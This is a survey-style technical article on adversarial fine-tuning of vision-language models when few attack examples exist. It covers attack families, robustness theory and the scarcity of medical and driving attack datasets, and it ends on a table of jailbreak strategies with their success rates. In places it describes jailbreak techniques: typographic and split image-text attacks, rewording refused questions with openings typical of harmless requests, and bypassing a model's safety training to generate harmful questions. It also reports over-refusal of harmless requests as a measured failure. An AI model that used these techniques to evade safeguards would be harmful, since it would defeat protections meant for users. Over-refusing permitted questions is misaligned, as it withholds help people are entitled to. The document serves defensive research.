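# Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models with Few Attack Examples

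## Adversarial fine-tuning, attack families and what counts as an unseen attack

A vision-language model takes images and text and returns text, a classification or an action. For example, it may answer a question about a chest X-ray or choose the next click in a screenshot to carry out a task. Anyone who controls part of the input can try to change the output, and the image is a convenient place to try. In adversarial fine-tuning, one of the standard defences, developers train an existing model further on attack inputs, each paired with the behaviour they want.

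Adversarial fine-tuning requires attack examples, and developers seldom have many in fields such as medicine or robotics, where few people have the expertise to label them. They train on the kind of attack they have and hope the protection carries over to other kinds. How likely that is depends on which parts of the model the training changed and how much the later attack differs from the earlier one. Researchers use the term "unseen attack" whether that difference is small or large.

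### The parts of the model and what training changes

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model. Many open models share this layout. LLaVA's image encoder, taken from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector, which was a single matrix in the first version, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the converted image together with the question and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

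Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages and kept the encoder frozen in both. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 instruction-and-answer examples. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this layout as a minimal template, with the encoder and most of the language model frozen.

Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) lets developers avoid updating billions of weights. It freezes each large weight matrix, trains two much smaller ones beside it and adds their product to the original. *OnceSelect* (2026), a work on choosing training data, uses a typical recipe. It puts LoRA adapters in every linear layer of the language model's attention and feed-forward blocks, trains the projector and freezes everything else. Training fewer weights does not guarantee that fine-tuning will change the model's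 behaviour less. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that a LoRA-tuned LLaVA complied with 10.6% of the harmful instructions in a text benchmark, against 6.5% for a fully tuned version trained on the same data. When they removed the harmful samples they had found in that data, the rates fell to 6.0% and 5.8%, which suggests that the LoRA-tuned model had learned more readily from those samples.

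Safety fine-tuning is supervised training on harmful requests answered with refusals, mixed with harmless requests answered normally. It mostly changes the language model, whereas training against altered pixels usually changes the image encoder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, trained only CLIP's image encoder, then swapped it into LLaVA without retraining the language model. There are exceptions, such as a method listed in the survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, that trains the projector and language model together on adversarial inputs. Training only one component leaves predictable gaps. A hardened encoder may still pass readable text in an image to a language model that hasn't been trained to resist it, and a language model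 trained to refuse still depends on the encoder's features, even when an attack has corrupted them.

### Two training objectives

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the objective of safety fine-tuning as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ is the weights being trained, $D_u$ is the set of unsafe examples with their intended replies, and $D_r$ is the set of ordinary examples included to keep the model useful. The two $\ell$ terms measure how far the model's output is from the intended replies on each set, and γ sets how much the ordinary examples count.

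A chest X-ray that shows fluid around the left lung can appear in training twice. In $D_r$, it is paired with a question about whether there is fluid around either lung, and the target is the correct answer. In $D_u$, it is paired with a request to support an insurance claim by reporting a broken rib that the X-ray does not show, and the target is a refusal. The encoder and projector turn the X-ray into image tokens, and the language model assigns a probability to each successive token of the target reply. The loss is high when those probabilities are low. Liu and colleagues compute it only on the answer's tokens. The training program adds the two losses, weighting the harmless one by γ, and takes one gradient step that makes both target replies more likely.

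Zong and colleagues took a similar approach with their dataset, VLGuard. They paired every harmless image with one safe and one unsafe instruction, which presumably makes it harder for a model to learn to refuse based on the image alone. The training set has about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. When they tuned finished models on it, they mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples, so the proportions of the mixture served the same purpose as γ.

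Nothing in this step looks for an attack. The model trains on the attacks that somebody collected, in the words in which they collected them. The second objective has a search built in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it for neural networks as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

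where x is an input, y its correct answer, δ a change to the input and S the set of changes the attacker may make. For images S is usually a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, often written as epsilon (ε). A budget of 4/255 means that no pixel value may move by more than 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

This step uses the same film with only its harmless question. The inner search starts from the film plus a little random noise. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss on the correct answer, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats. Wang and colleagues used ten rounds. The result looks like the same X-ray to a radiologist but makes the model less likely to answer "fluid on the left". The outer step then holds the altered film fixed and changes the weights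 to make the correct answer more probable again. The next time the film comes up, the search starts again against the new weights. When developers train only the encoder, they can use a target among its image features instead of the written answer.

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify the outer step. Under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks violate those conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the team's experiments. The inner step is also an approximation, since no one calculates the true maximum. The team restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods get close to the worst case, though it cannot exclude a rare, much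 worse input. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S works, but the objective gives no guarantee about changes outside S.

The first objective requires a stock of attack examples, which is a problem for a developer who has few. The second generates a new attack at every step, so the only data it requires are ordinary films with correct answers. But a program must be able to search S. A cap on pixel change takes one line to write, while the set of all misleading sentences that might appear on a web page is much harder to specify. For attacks of that sort, developers go back to collecting or generating examples, and again have too few.

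### Four attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work through the same channel. Four matter here.

Pixel perturbations are small changes to pixel values across an image, which the attacker optimises to make the model produce an error or a harmful reply. The image looks unchanged or nearly unchanged to a person.

Attackers can put a request inside an image, as text or a diagram that the model can read. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), whose *OmniSafeBench-MM* collects 13 attack methods and 15 defences, attribute this weakness to the order in which developers build these models. Safety training mostly uses typed text, so it can fail to stop a request shown as a picture of text.

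In the third family, the attacker splits a harmful request between image and text, so that each part looks harmless and the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines them. A filter that checks the image and text separately is likely to miss the attack.

Visual prompt injection places instructions in the model's visual input, such as a web page, to divert the model from the user's task. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in the second and third families the user is usually the attacker, trying to get output the model should refuse to give.

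Physical changes to a scene are a way of delivering an attack, not a fifth family. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, mention earlier work with patches on stop signs and modified eyeglass frames. The family of a sticker attack depends on whether the sticker carries an optimised pattern or a legible sentence.

These attack families can overlap. Li and colleagues discuss FigStep, a well-known attack that renders harmful instructions as text in an image, both as an attack through the image alone and as an attack on the combination of image and text. They also cite pixel perturbations that make a model acting as an agent leak a user's conversations, an aim that resembles that of prompt injection. Whether a test family is new to a defence therefore depends partly on how the tester defines the families, and a careful tester states those definitions.

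### Measuring protection

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Measuring it requires a rule for what counts as success. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Under that rule, a rambling, useless reply counts as a success and an apology followed by harmful advice counts as a failure, so they also checked their results with a separate classifier. Jia and colleagues score each reply on its harmfulness, whether it addresses the original request, and how much detail it gives.

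A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but its over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 100%. Something similar happened when Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone, without ordinary examples. On their own test images, attack success fell from 87.5% to 0.5% for harmful instructions paired with harmless pictures, and from 72.6% to zero for harmful pictures. But over-refusal on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, rose from 8.8% to 58.4%. When the training mixture included 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, over-refusal was 19.2%, and attack success on both image tests stayed below 1%.

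The average score on ordinary image-and-language benchmarks hardly changed in any of these versions. The original model scored 61.4, and the one that refused most of the alarming-sounding questions scored 61.6. A developer who looked only at attack success and general ability would have thought the defence was nearly perfect.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by an attack. A model that refuses every request does badly on this measure, because a refusal is the wrong answer to a question about fluid in the chest. Robust accuracy should always be reported with the attack's budget. Across 11 image-classification datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the original CLIP averaged 76.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% at a budget of 2/255. Their fine-tuned encoder averaged 38.9% at 2/255 and 23.0% at 4/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 57.4%.

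### Degrees of novelty

Kang and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the defence's designer did not know about it and it does not change what a human would consider the correct label. This definition covers many kinds of attack. Suppose a hospital's model has been adversarially fine-tuned on chest X-rays, with pixel perturbations from one search method at a budget of 4/255. A tester can then make an attack new to the model in at least six ways.

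| What is new | The test on the hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Input | Another patient's film, same method, same budget |
| Strength | The budget rises to 8/255 |
| Method, same family | A different search, or a smooth warp of the film in place of pixel noise |
| Family | Misleading lettering in the film's margin |
| Domain | Photographs of skin, altered as in training |
| Attacker | Someone who studies the defended model and fits the attack to it |

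Any proper test uses new inputs, so success on them shows only that the model has not just memorised its training examples. Inputs about an unfamiliar subject can fall into this category too. Zong and colleagues removed privacy-related examples from a small training set and found that the tuned model still refused all the privacy-related test images. They fairly describe this as generalising to unseen categories of harm, but the requests reached the model through the same channel as in training.

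Defences often fail against attacks stronger than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was as high or higher at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3. Wang and colleagues trained at 4/255 and tested at 2/255 and 4/255, so their figures don't show what happens at 8/255. Testing only with weak attacks can also hide a failure against a different type of attack. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on one type of pixel noise also seemed to resist image warping, until they increased the warping.

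A model trained against one attack can fail against a new method from the same family. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on a one-step search had no resistance to a many-step search with the same budget. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers against noise with a capped change to each pixel, then tested them on six other distortions, including warps and simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as the best model trained against the attack being tested. Raising the training budget from 4 to 16 increased the score on the trained attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the other six from 42.3 to 37.5. An ordinary classifier scored 14.0 on those six, so some protection carried over, but past a certain point, raising the training budget further reduced it. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation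 Types* (2019) reports that training against warps transferred poorly to other perturbations and sometimes made them more effective.

The phrase "generalises to unseen attacks" is therefore not very informative by itself. One person could apply it to the classifier because it scored 89.1 on new test images, while another could reject it for the same classifier because of the 37.5 score.

Testing a defense against a new attack family requires a held-out-family test, in which that family contributed no training examples. Zong and colleagues ran something close to this when they tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset. The attack success rate fell from 6.5% to zero for typed harmful instructions, but only from 90.4% to 87.0% for FigStep, which puts the instructions in images as text. Tuning on VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate to zero, although VLGuard was not built from FigStep's images.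 This may not show transfer to a new family, because VLGuard takes some of its pictures from collections of memes and advertisements, which usually contain words. The tuning data therefore probably included text in images, and only FigStep's way of using it was new.

Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on captioned everyday photographs. At 2/255, its robust accuracy was 69.8% on a dataset of common objects but only 9.9% on satellite images. Most of the loss on satellite images came before any attack, because fine-tuning had already cut accuracy on unaltered ones from 63.1% to 16.3%. X-rays also differ greatly from everyday photographs, so a hospital adopting such an encoder would want to check its accuracy on unaltered X-rays first.

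An adaptive attack is one adjusted to the particular defence under test, and it can be combined with any of the other changes. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of this adjustment with everything else held fixed. Their defended classifier of small colour photographs scored 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% against a seven-step attack computed on an undefended copy of the network. Its score fell to 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained defended copy, and to 50.0% when it was computed on the defended network itself. Li and colleagues observe that many defences for multimodal models have been tested only against fixed attacks, so their accuracy under adaptive attacks is unknown.

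An adaptive attack can look similar to the training data. Chen and colleagues counted the opening words of questions in VLGuard and found some strongly associated with refusals and others with normal answers. They then took harmful questions that a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA had almost always refused and reworded them to begin with words typical of the harmless set. One rewording per question succeeded 29% of the time, three or more succeeded for over half the questions, and with further tries the rate approached 90%. Paraphrases without such an opening remained ineffective. Those paraphrases were also new to the model, so a tester who had tried only them would have reported that the defence held.

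## Theory: how many examples robustness needs and when it carries over

Training a model to resist an attack may take far more data than training it to do the ordinary task, even when the developer knows exactly which attack is coming. Researchers have proved this for simple artificial data, along with some limits on how far protection against one attack extends to another. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the attacker makes a bounded change to a list of numbers and that the correct answer stays the same. Those assumptions fit pixel perturbations fairly well but fit the other three attack families badly.

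### A task that one example can teach

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, which could be pixel values. The inputs of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and the centres of the two clouds are opposites:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$$

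θ* is the centre of the positive class, σ is the noise in each coordinate and c is a constant. A typical coordinate of θ* has size 1, so when d is large the noise in any single coordinate can be much bigger than the signal. A classifier can still do well by adding up weak evidence from all the coordinates, and one labelled example is enough to build it. The learner multiplies x by its label and uses the result as the weight vector. With high probability, this classifier errs at most 1% of the time.

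Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to ε. If the learner averages n labelled examples, the error under attack is at most 1% once n reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ (for ε up to 1/4, and not so tiny that one example still suffices). Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm of any kind does much better than guessing when n is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. The number of examples required therefore satisfies

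$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

A rough calculation gives the √d. Averaging n examples leaves noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight, while the evidence for the correct class adds up to about d. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction reduces that total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ while n is small. The reduction is smaller than d only if n exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. The errors in the weights mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but the attack makes them add up.

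A better algorithm cannot avoid the problem, because the data contain too little information. Suppose the centre θ* is drawn at random. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* has small coordinates. If none of them exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the examples the learner has seen, both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so no classifier can distinguish them. The attack uses one fixed perturbation per class, so the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is in use.

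A 32 × 32 colour picture has d = 3,072, and a 224 × 224 one has d = 150,528. With ε held fixed, √d rises from 55 to 388, so the number of examples that suffices is 7 times larger. The lower bound rises only 4.7 times, because it divides √d by log d. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy in both cases. The constants are unspecified, so only these ratios are meaningful.

I would be wrong to apply the factor of seven to X-rays, though, and so would a hospital.

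Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a sharper film does not contain 49 times as many independent measurements. In the Gaussian model, the noise also grows with d by construction. The number of examples needed also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues tried a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. They suspected that this is why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, had been easy to defend. A similar rounding layer reduced the data required on digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

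On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images completely but scored only 47% on attacked test images, against about 87% on unaltered ones. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar artificial data, extra examples can widen the gap in error on unaltered inputs between adversarially trained and ordinary models.

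### Unlabelled images can replace most of the labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model and asked whether the extra examples need labels. They scaled it so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a classifier with an ordinary error of at most one third. Learning a robust classifier from labelled data alone takes roughly $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ examples, which is far more than $n_0$ when d is large. They proved that $n_0$ labels are enough if the learner also has

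$$\tilde{n} \;\ge\; 288\, n_0\, \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled inputs. The expected error under attack is then at most 0.1%.

The method is self-training. The learner builds a classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and averages those inputs with signs set by the guesses. Each wrong guess cancels a right one, so if two thirds are right, about a third of the true signal remains, while the noise averages away as the inputs accumulate. The weaker signal does no harm because a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason why unlabelled data helps. They split robust error into an accuracy part, which requires labels, and a stability part, which doesn't because it measures only whether predictions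 change under attack.

The idea worked on photographs when Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. They reached 62.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for a leading earlier method. On a set of house-number photographs, replacing the guessed labels with true ones added at most one percentage point. Ordinary self-training on the same CIFAR-10 images gave no robustness, so the extra images helped only with a robust training loss.

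This is good news for a hospital with an archive of unlabelled films, provided the films suit the task. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, 1/α times as many relevant inputs are needed. If one film in ten were relevant, the hospital would need ten times as many relevant films and a hundred times as many films overall. The archive does not help against attacks that work through words, because ordinary films contain no injected instructions to learn from.

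### When two kinds of protection conflict

More examples can't make a model robust to two attacks if resisting one makes it vulnerable to the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a task in which this happens. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which equals the label y with probability $p_0$, and d weak features with $x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1)$ and $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$.

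One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η (the set $S_\infty$). The other may make changes that total at most 2 across all features (the set $S_1$). Writing R for the error rate under attack, they proved that every classifier f satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R(f; S_\infty) + R(f; S_1)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer does just as well.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.02, but their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. The first attacker leaves the strong feature unchanged and shifts each weak feature by 0.04, which reverses the mean of the sum. The second uses its whole budget to reverse the strong feature. A positive input after the first attack now has exactly the same distribution as a negative input after the second, so any change to a classifier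 that raises its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other equally.

Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same conflict between robustness to small changes in every feature and robustness to small rotations or shifts of an image. They also proved that, for certain linear classifiers, an attacker who mixes the two attacks does more damage than one who picks the stronger attack for each input. Training against each attack separately may therefore not protect against the mixture.

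Real images contain many more features than this task, and the conflict is usually milder. In experiments, models trained on several attacks at once typically had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on each attack alone. Handwritten digits were an exception, with a model trained on three types of pixel noise reaching only about 50% robust accuracy. This was partly because training had hidden the gradients that the attacks relied on without removing the weakness.

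The theorem does not cover lettering in an image, but it suggests testing whether a model that learns to rely less on faint texture relies more on large, clear shapes, such as letters.

### A bound for attacks the developer did not foresee

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked how much worse a model can do when the attacker has more freedom than the developer assumed. Let S(x) be the altered versions of an input that the model trained against, and T(x) a larger set that includes them all. They divide the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier on top, and define the variation of the features as

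$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

The increase in expected worst-case loss then satisfies

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma_G\, V(h,T)$$

where ρ and σ_G cap how quickly the loss and the classifier's output can change. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so their features can differ by no more than the variation, and the losses can differ only in proportion.

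The developer does not know T, so they cannot calculate the variation over it. Dai and colleagues instead looked for an "expansion function", a rule that caps the variation over T using the variation over S. They proved that one exists for certain linear feature extractors and norm-bounded attacks. They also measured 315 saved neural networks and found that a straight line capped the variation over T when the attacker got a larger pixel budget or a second type of pixel noise. In general, an expansion function is not guaranteed to exist. If the developer trained only on unaltered images, the variation over S is zero for every model and gives no information about T.

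Their regulariser follows from the bound. During training, a search finds two altered copies of the same image whose features are as far apart as possible, and the loss penalises that distance. On CIFAR-10, with training on one type of pixel noise, the penalty raised accuracy against an attacker who could also warp the image from 0.8% to 34.4%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy against all the tested attacks together rose from 0.3% to only 11.8%. For a larger network trained on another type of noise, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 13 points.

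The 2022 bound requires the new attack set to contain the old one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed that condition. Their bound adds how far each of the two attacks can shift the model's output from its output on the clean image. It applies when a developer fine-tunes a model each time a new attack appears, which Dai and colleagues found can destroy protection against older attacks. Penalising these shifts in the model's output raised accuracy against the worst of three attacks by about 5.5 points.

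Neither bound helps much against lettering. X-rays usually carry an L or R to mark the patient's side, and a model that reports fluid on the left has to read that letter, so its features must change a good deal when an L becomes an R. If T includes changes of lettering, the variation is large for any model that can do this task, and a penalty strong enough to shrink it would stop the model from reading. Suppressing a feature harms any task that depends on it, and one robot defence lost colour information this way.

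The assumption that the correct answer stays fixed fails for attacks that draw a harmful request inside an image and for attacks that split one between image and text. The developer wants the model to refuse these requests but answer harmless versions normally. Under visual prompt injection, the desired behaviour does stay fixed, but the set of possible changes is as hard to specify for a proof as for training.

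### What a robust encoder passes on

Developers often start from someone else's encoder and train a small component on top. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, analysed the simplest version, f(x) = Wg(x), where g is the encoder and W a single linear layer. With high probability, the loss that an attack adds satisfies

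$$L_{\text{adv}} - L \;\le\; C\,\|W\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

C limits how quickly the loss can change, and the loss determines how the size of W is measured. The average in the middle is the encoder's adversarial sensitivity score. It requires no labels, so a developer can calculate it before training anything. A second theorem guarantees that an attack won't change a prediction if it moves the features by less than the classifier's margin, adjusted for the size of the weights. The margin is the chosen class's lead over its rivals.

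Nern and colleagues tested an encoder that had been robustly trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Its score was 1.3 on ImageNet and 2.8 on photographs of outdoor scenes, where a linear classifier kept 85.3% accuracy under attack. The much higher score of 53.2 on small pictures of clothing correctly indicated poor robustness, as the classifier there reached 87% accuracy on unaltered pictures but 0% under attack. The guarantee for individual predictions was much too cautious. In one test, only 13.4% of images met its condition, although 42.2% resisted the attack.

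The score lost its predictive value when the encoder was fine-tuned as well, and it is separate from measurements of how well robust encoders transfer to vision-language models. LLaVA's encoder feeds a whole language model rather than a single linear layer. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a related bound for decoders whose output changes at a limited rate, but a language model's limit could be too large for the bound to be informative. A hospital could still calculate the score on its own unlabelled films. A high score would be a reason to worry, but a low one would not rule out vulnerability to misleading text.

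### Theory for models with several kinds of input

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends some of these ideas to several input types. *SAGG* (2026) considers M types, each with its own encoder, feeding one linear classifier. If the classifier's margin is Δ and $L^u$ caps the sensitivity to input u, no attack can change the prediction while the change to each input is smaller than

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{M\sum_{u}(L^u)^2}}$$

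Adding a second, equally sensitive input halves this radius if the margin stays the same, because the attacker can alter both inputs. A useful second input may also widen the margin, and *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives greater robustness from larger margins in the separate inputs. Both results are for models that keep the inputs separate until the final step, whereas LLaVA's language model mixes image and word tokens throughout. They also measure an attack by how much it alters the inputs, but a request split between image and text may contain no alteration.

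Models such as CLIP tend to place images and texts in separate regions of their shared feature space. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves a link between a wider gap separating these regions and less consistent retrieval when the features change slightly.

The theory closest to the problem of few attack examples concerns a simplified transformer, not a vision-language model. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, trained such a model against attacks on many Gaussian tasks. The model then received N clean, labelled examples of a new task in its input, with no change to its weights. With enough layers, the gap between its error under attack and the lowest error any classifier could achieve can shrink in proportion to 1/N. A model with ordinary pretraining cannot reach that lowest error even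 with unlimited data. The model therefore needs attack examples during pretraining but not for each new task.

The new tasks, however, are rotated versions of the training tasks, and the attacker has the same kind of budget as before. Kumano also found that robust prediction takes more examples than ordinary prediction. For text, Kumano cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training against short adversarial suffixes (strings added to a model's input) can improve resistance to longer ones. The longer suffixes are a stronger attack, but they belong to the same family.

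## Dataset records: why specialised fields have few labelled attacks

A developer who reports having too few attack examples may lack any of three things: labelled images from the field, such as X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis; realistic attacks that a specialist has judged harmful; or records of real attacks on working systems. A hospital can have plenty of labelled images but no examples of either kind of attack. Different attack families require different kinds of data.

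A program can compute pixel perturbations from ordinary labelled medical images, so the main limit is the supply of images, which is uneven. For *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gathered 111,420 images from existing medical datasets, in 18 combinations of scan type and body part. The main version of their dataset, 3MAD, has 12,000 mammograms but only 467 breast ultrasound images. A few hundred images may not be enough for a model to learn the ordinary task, and Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests that learning to be robust can take many more.

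When an attacker writes a harmful request inside an image, the image is easy to make because a program can turn any sentence into a picture. The developer's harder task is deciding which requests a medical model should refuse, which often takes medical knowledge. This is harder still when the attacker splits the request between image and text. For example, a request to describe a broken rib for an insurer is ordinary unless the X-ray shows no broken rib, in which case it is fraudulent, so only someone who can read X-rays can label it.

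Labelling visual prompt injection rarely requires such expertise. If a user asks an agent to book an appointment and the agent clicks on a forged security warning instead, anyone can see that the attack worked. But developers lack records of what real attackers write, where they put it and how often it succeeds. Researchers invent plausible attacks instead, and a model trained on those may learn to recognise the researchers' style.

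### Why the examples are hard to get

In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2025) attribute the lack of safety datasets for medical models to the cost of specialists. They note that researchers can pay members of the public to write questions and answers about everyday photographs, whereas questions about a scan require trained medical staff. Huang and colleagues avoided this cost by having GPT-4 write their harmful questions and by scoring the replies with a list of refusal phrases, a method Zong and colleagues also used. This meant no doctor had to judge the advice in the replies.

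Language models could do more of the writing if developers hadn't trained the best ones to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o refused to write harmful clinical questions for Xue and colleagues, so they used WizardLM-13B, a smaller model without built-in safety restrictions. In pilot runs for *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that their generator sometimes refused to write a deceptive screen message. Jia and colleagues kept a second model as a backup for when GPT-4o's output was unsatisfactory. For *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) got their harmful questions from Google's Gemma 3 by bypassing its safety training.

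A model that never refuses a request still lacks a doctor's judgement. One of Xue and colleagues' examples of an "unsafe" question is whether to prescribe antibiotics for every viral infection. A doctor would say no, because antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a model trained to refuse the question would withhold correct and useful advice. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the quality of their generated examples, but a medical reviewer would probably have moved this one to the harmless set.

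It is harder to say how much privacy rules contribute. Huang and colleagues took all their images from existing datasets, so they presumably did not need new permission from patients or hospitals, but they could use only what hospitals had already released. An attack that exploits a conflict between a scan and the patient's history would require both records together, and linked records are harder to anonymise than a single scan.

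In driving and robotics, somebody may have to stage the attack. A carmaker testing stickers on road signs has to make the stickers, put them on signs on a closed road and film them while driving past. Filming ten stickers from five distances in four kinds of light produces 200 recordings but only ten different attacks. Editing stickers into existing footage is much cheaper, but it may miss the glare and blur that determine whether they show up clearly on a real camera.

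Records of real incidents are probably the scarcest. Wang and colleagues invented the deceptive messages in MMA-SafetyBench, and say their results measure how susceptible models are under controlled conditions, not how often attacks happen in use. 3MAD has no recorded incidents either. A company that discovers an attack has reasons to keep it private, since disclosure could embarrass it, expose customers' data or teach others the method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a field with few published incidents has had few attacks or has disclosed few of them.

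In a small field, computing cost is less of an obstacle than experts' time. Huang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, with eight GPUs in three hours, although they allowed only ten rounds of search per attack. Zhu and colleagues automatically built a general benchmark of 4,000 samples in 7.57 days, whereas a manual one takes months. They put the total cost at $1.34 in language model fees, which leaves out their 16 GPUs. If all 16 ran the whole time, they used about 2,900 GPU-hours, which would cost thousands of dollars at an assumed rent of one or two dollars an hour. Even so, a hospital could rent GPUs more easily than it could free its radiologists to judge thousands of requests.

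Attacks can also lose their effect when the model changes. Huang and colleagues computed pixel perturbations on LLaVA-Med and tried them on four other medical models. On three, harmful requests succeeded slightly less often with the altered images than with the originals. On the fourth, the success rate rose from 67.7% to 74.4%. A developer can compute new perturbations for each new model, but attacks that people wrote or staged take a lot of work to replace.

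### PHANTOM, a large general collection

A hospital or carmaker that can't build its own dataset might look for one to download. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides 47,524 ready-made attacks, released in June 2026 for groups without the computing power to generate them. The dataset began with 7,826 intents, each a short statement of something harmful that a user might want. An attack strategy turned an intent into a sample with an image and a prompt, or several of each for a conversation. Each intent has about six samples on average.

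Gallivanone and colleagues compared 13 attack strategies on success rate and generation time, using 50 samples against a single model. For the dataset, they mostly kept the strategies that gave the most success for the time spent. BAP was much slower than the others, but they kept it partly because one perturbed image works with many different requests. The table lists the number of samples from each strategy and its success rate against three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

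| Strategy | What the model receives | Samples | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | A perturbed photograph and a reworded request | 13,070 | 8% | 44% | 39% |
| IDEATOR | A conversation with generated images | 1,889 | 9% | 33% | 26% |
| MML | Disguised text in an image | 13,283 | 56% | 3% | 15% |
| FC Attack | A flowchart | 8,267 | 71% | 63% | 67% |
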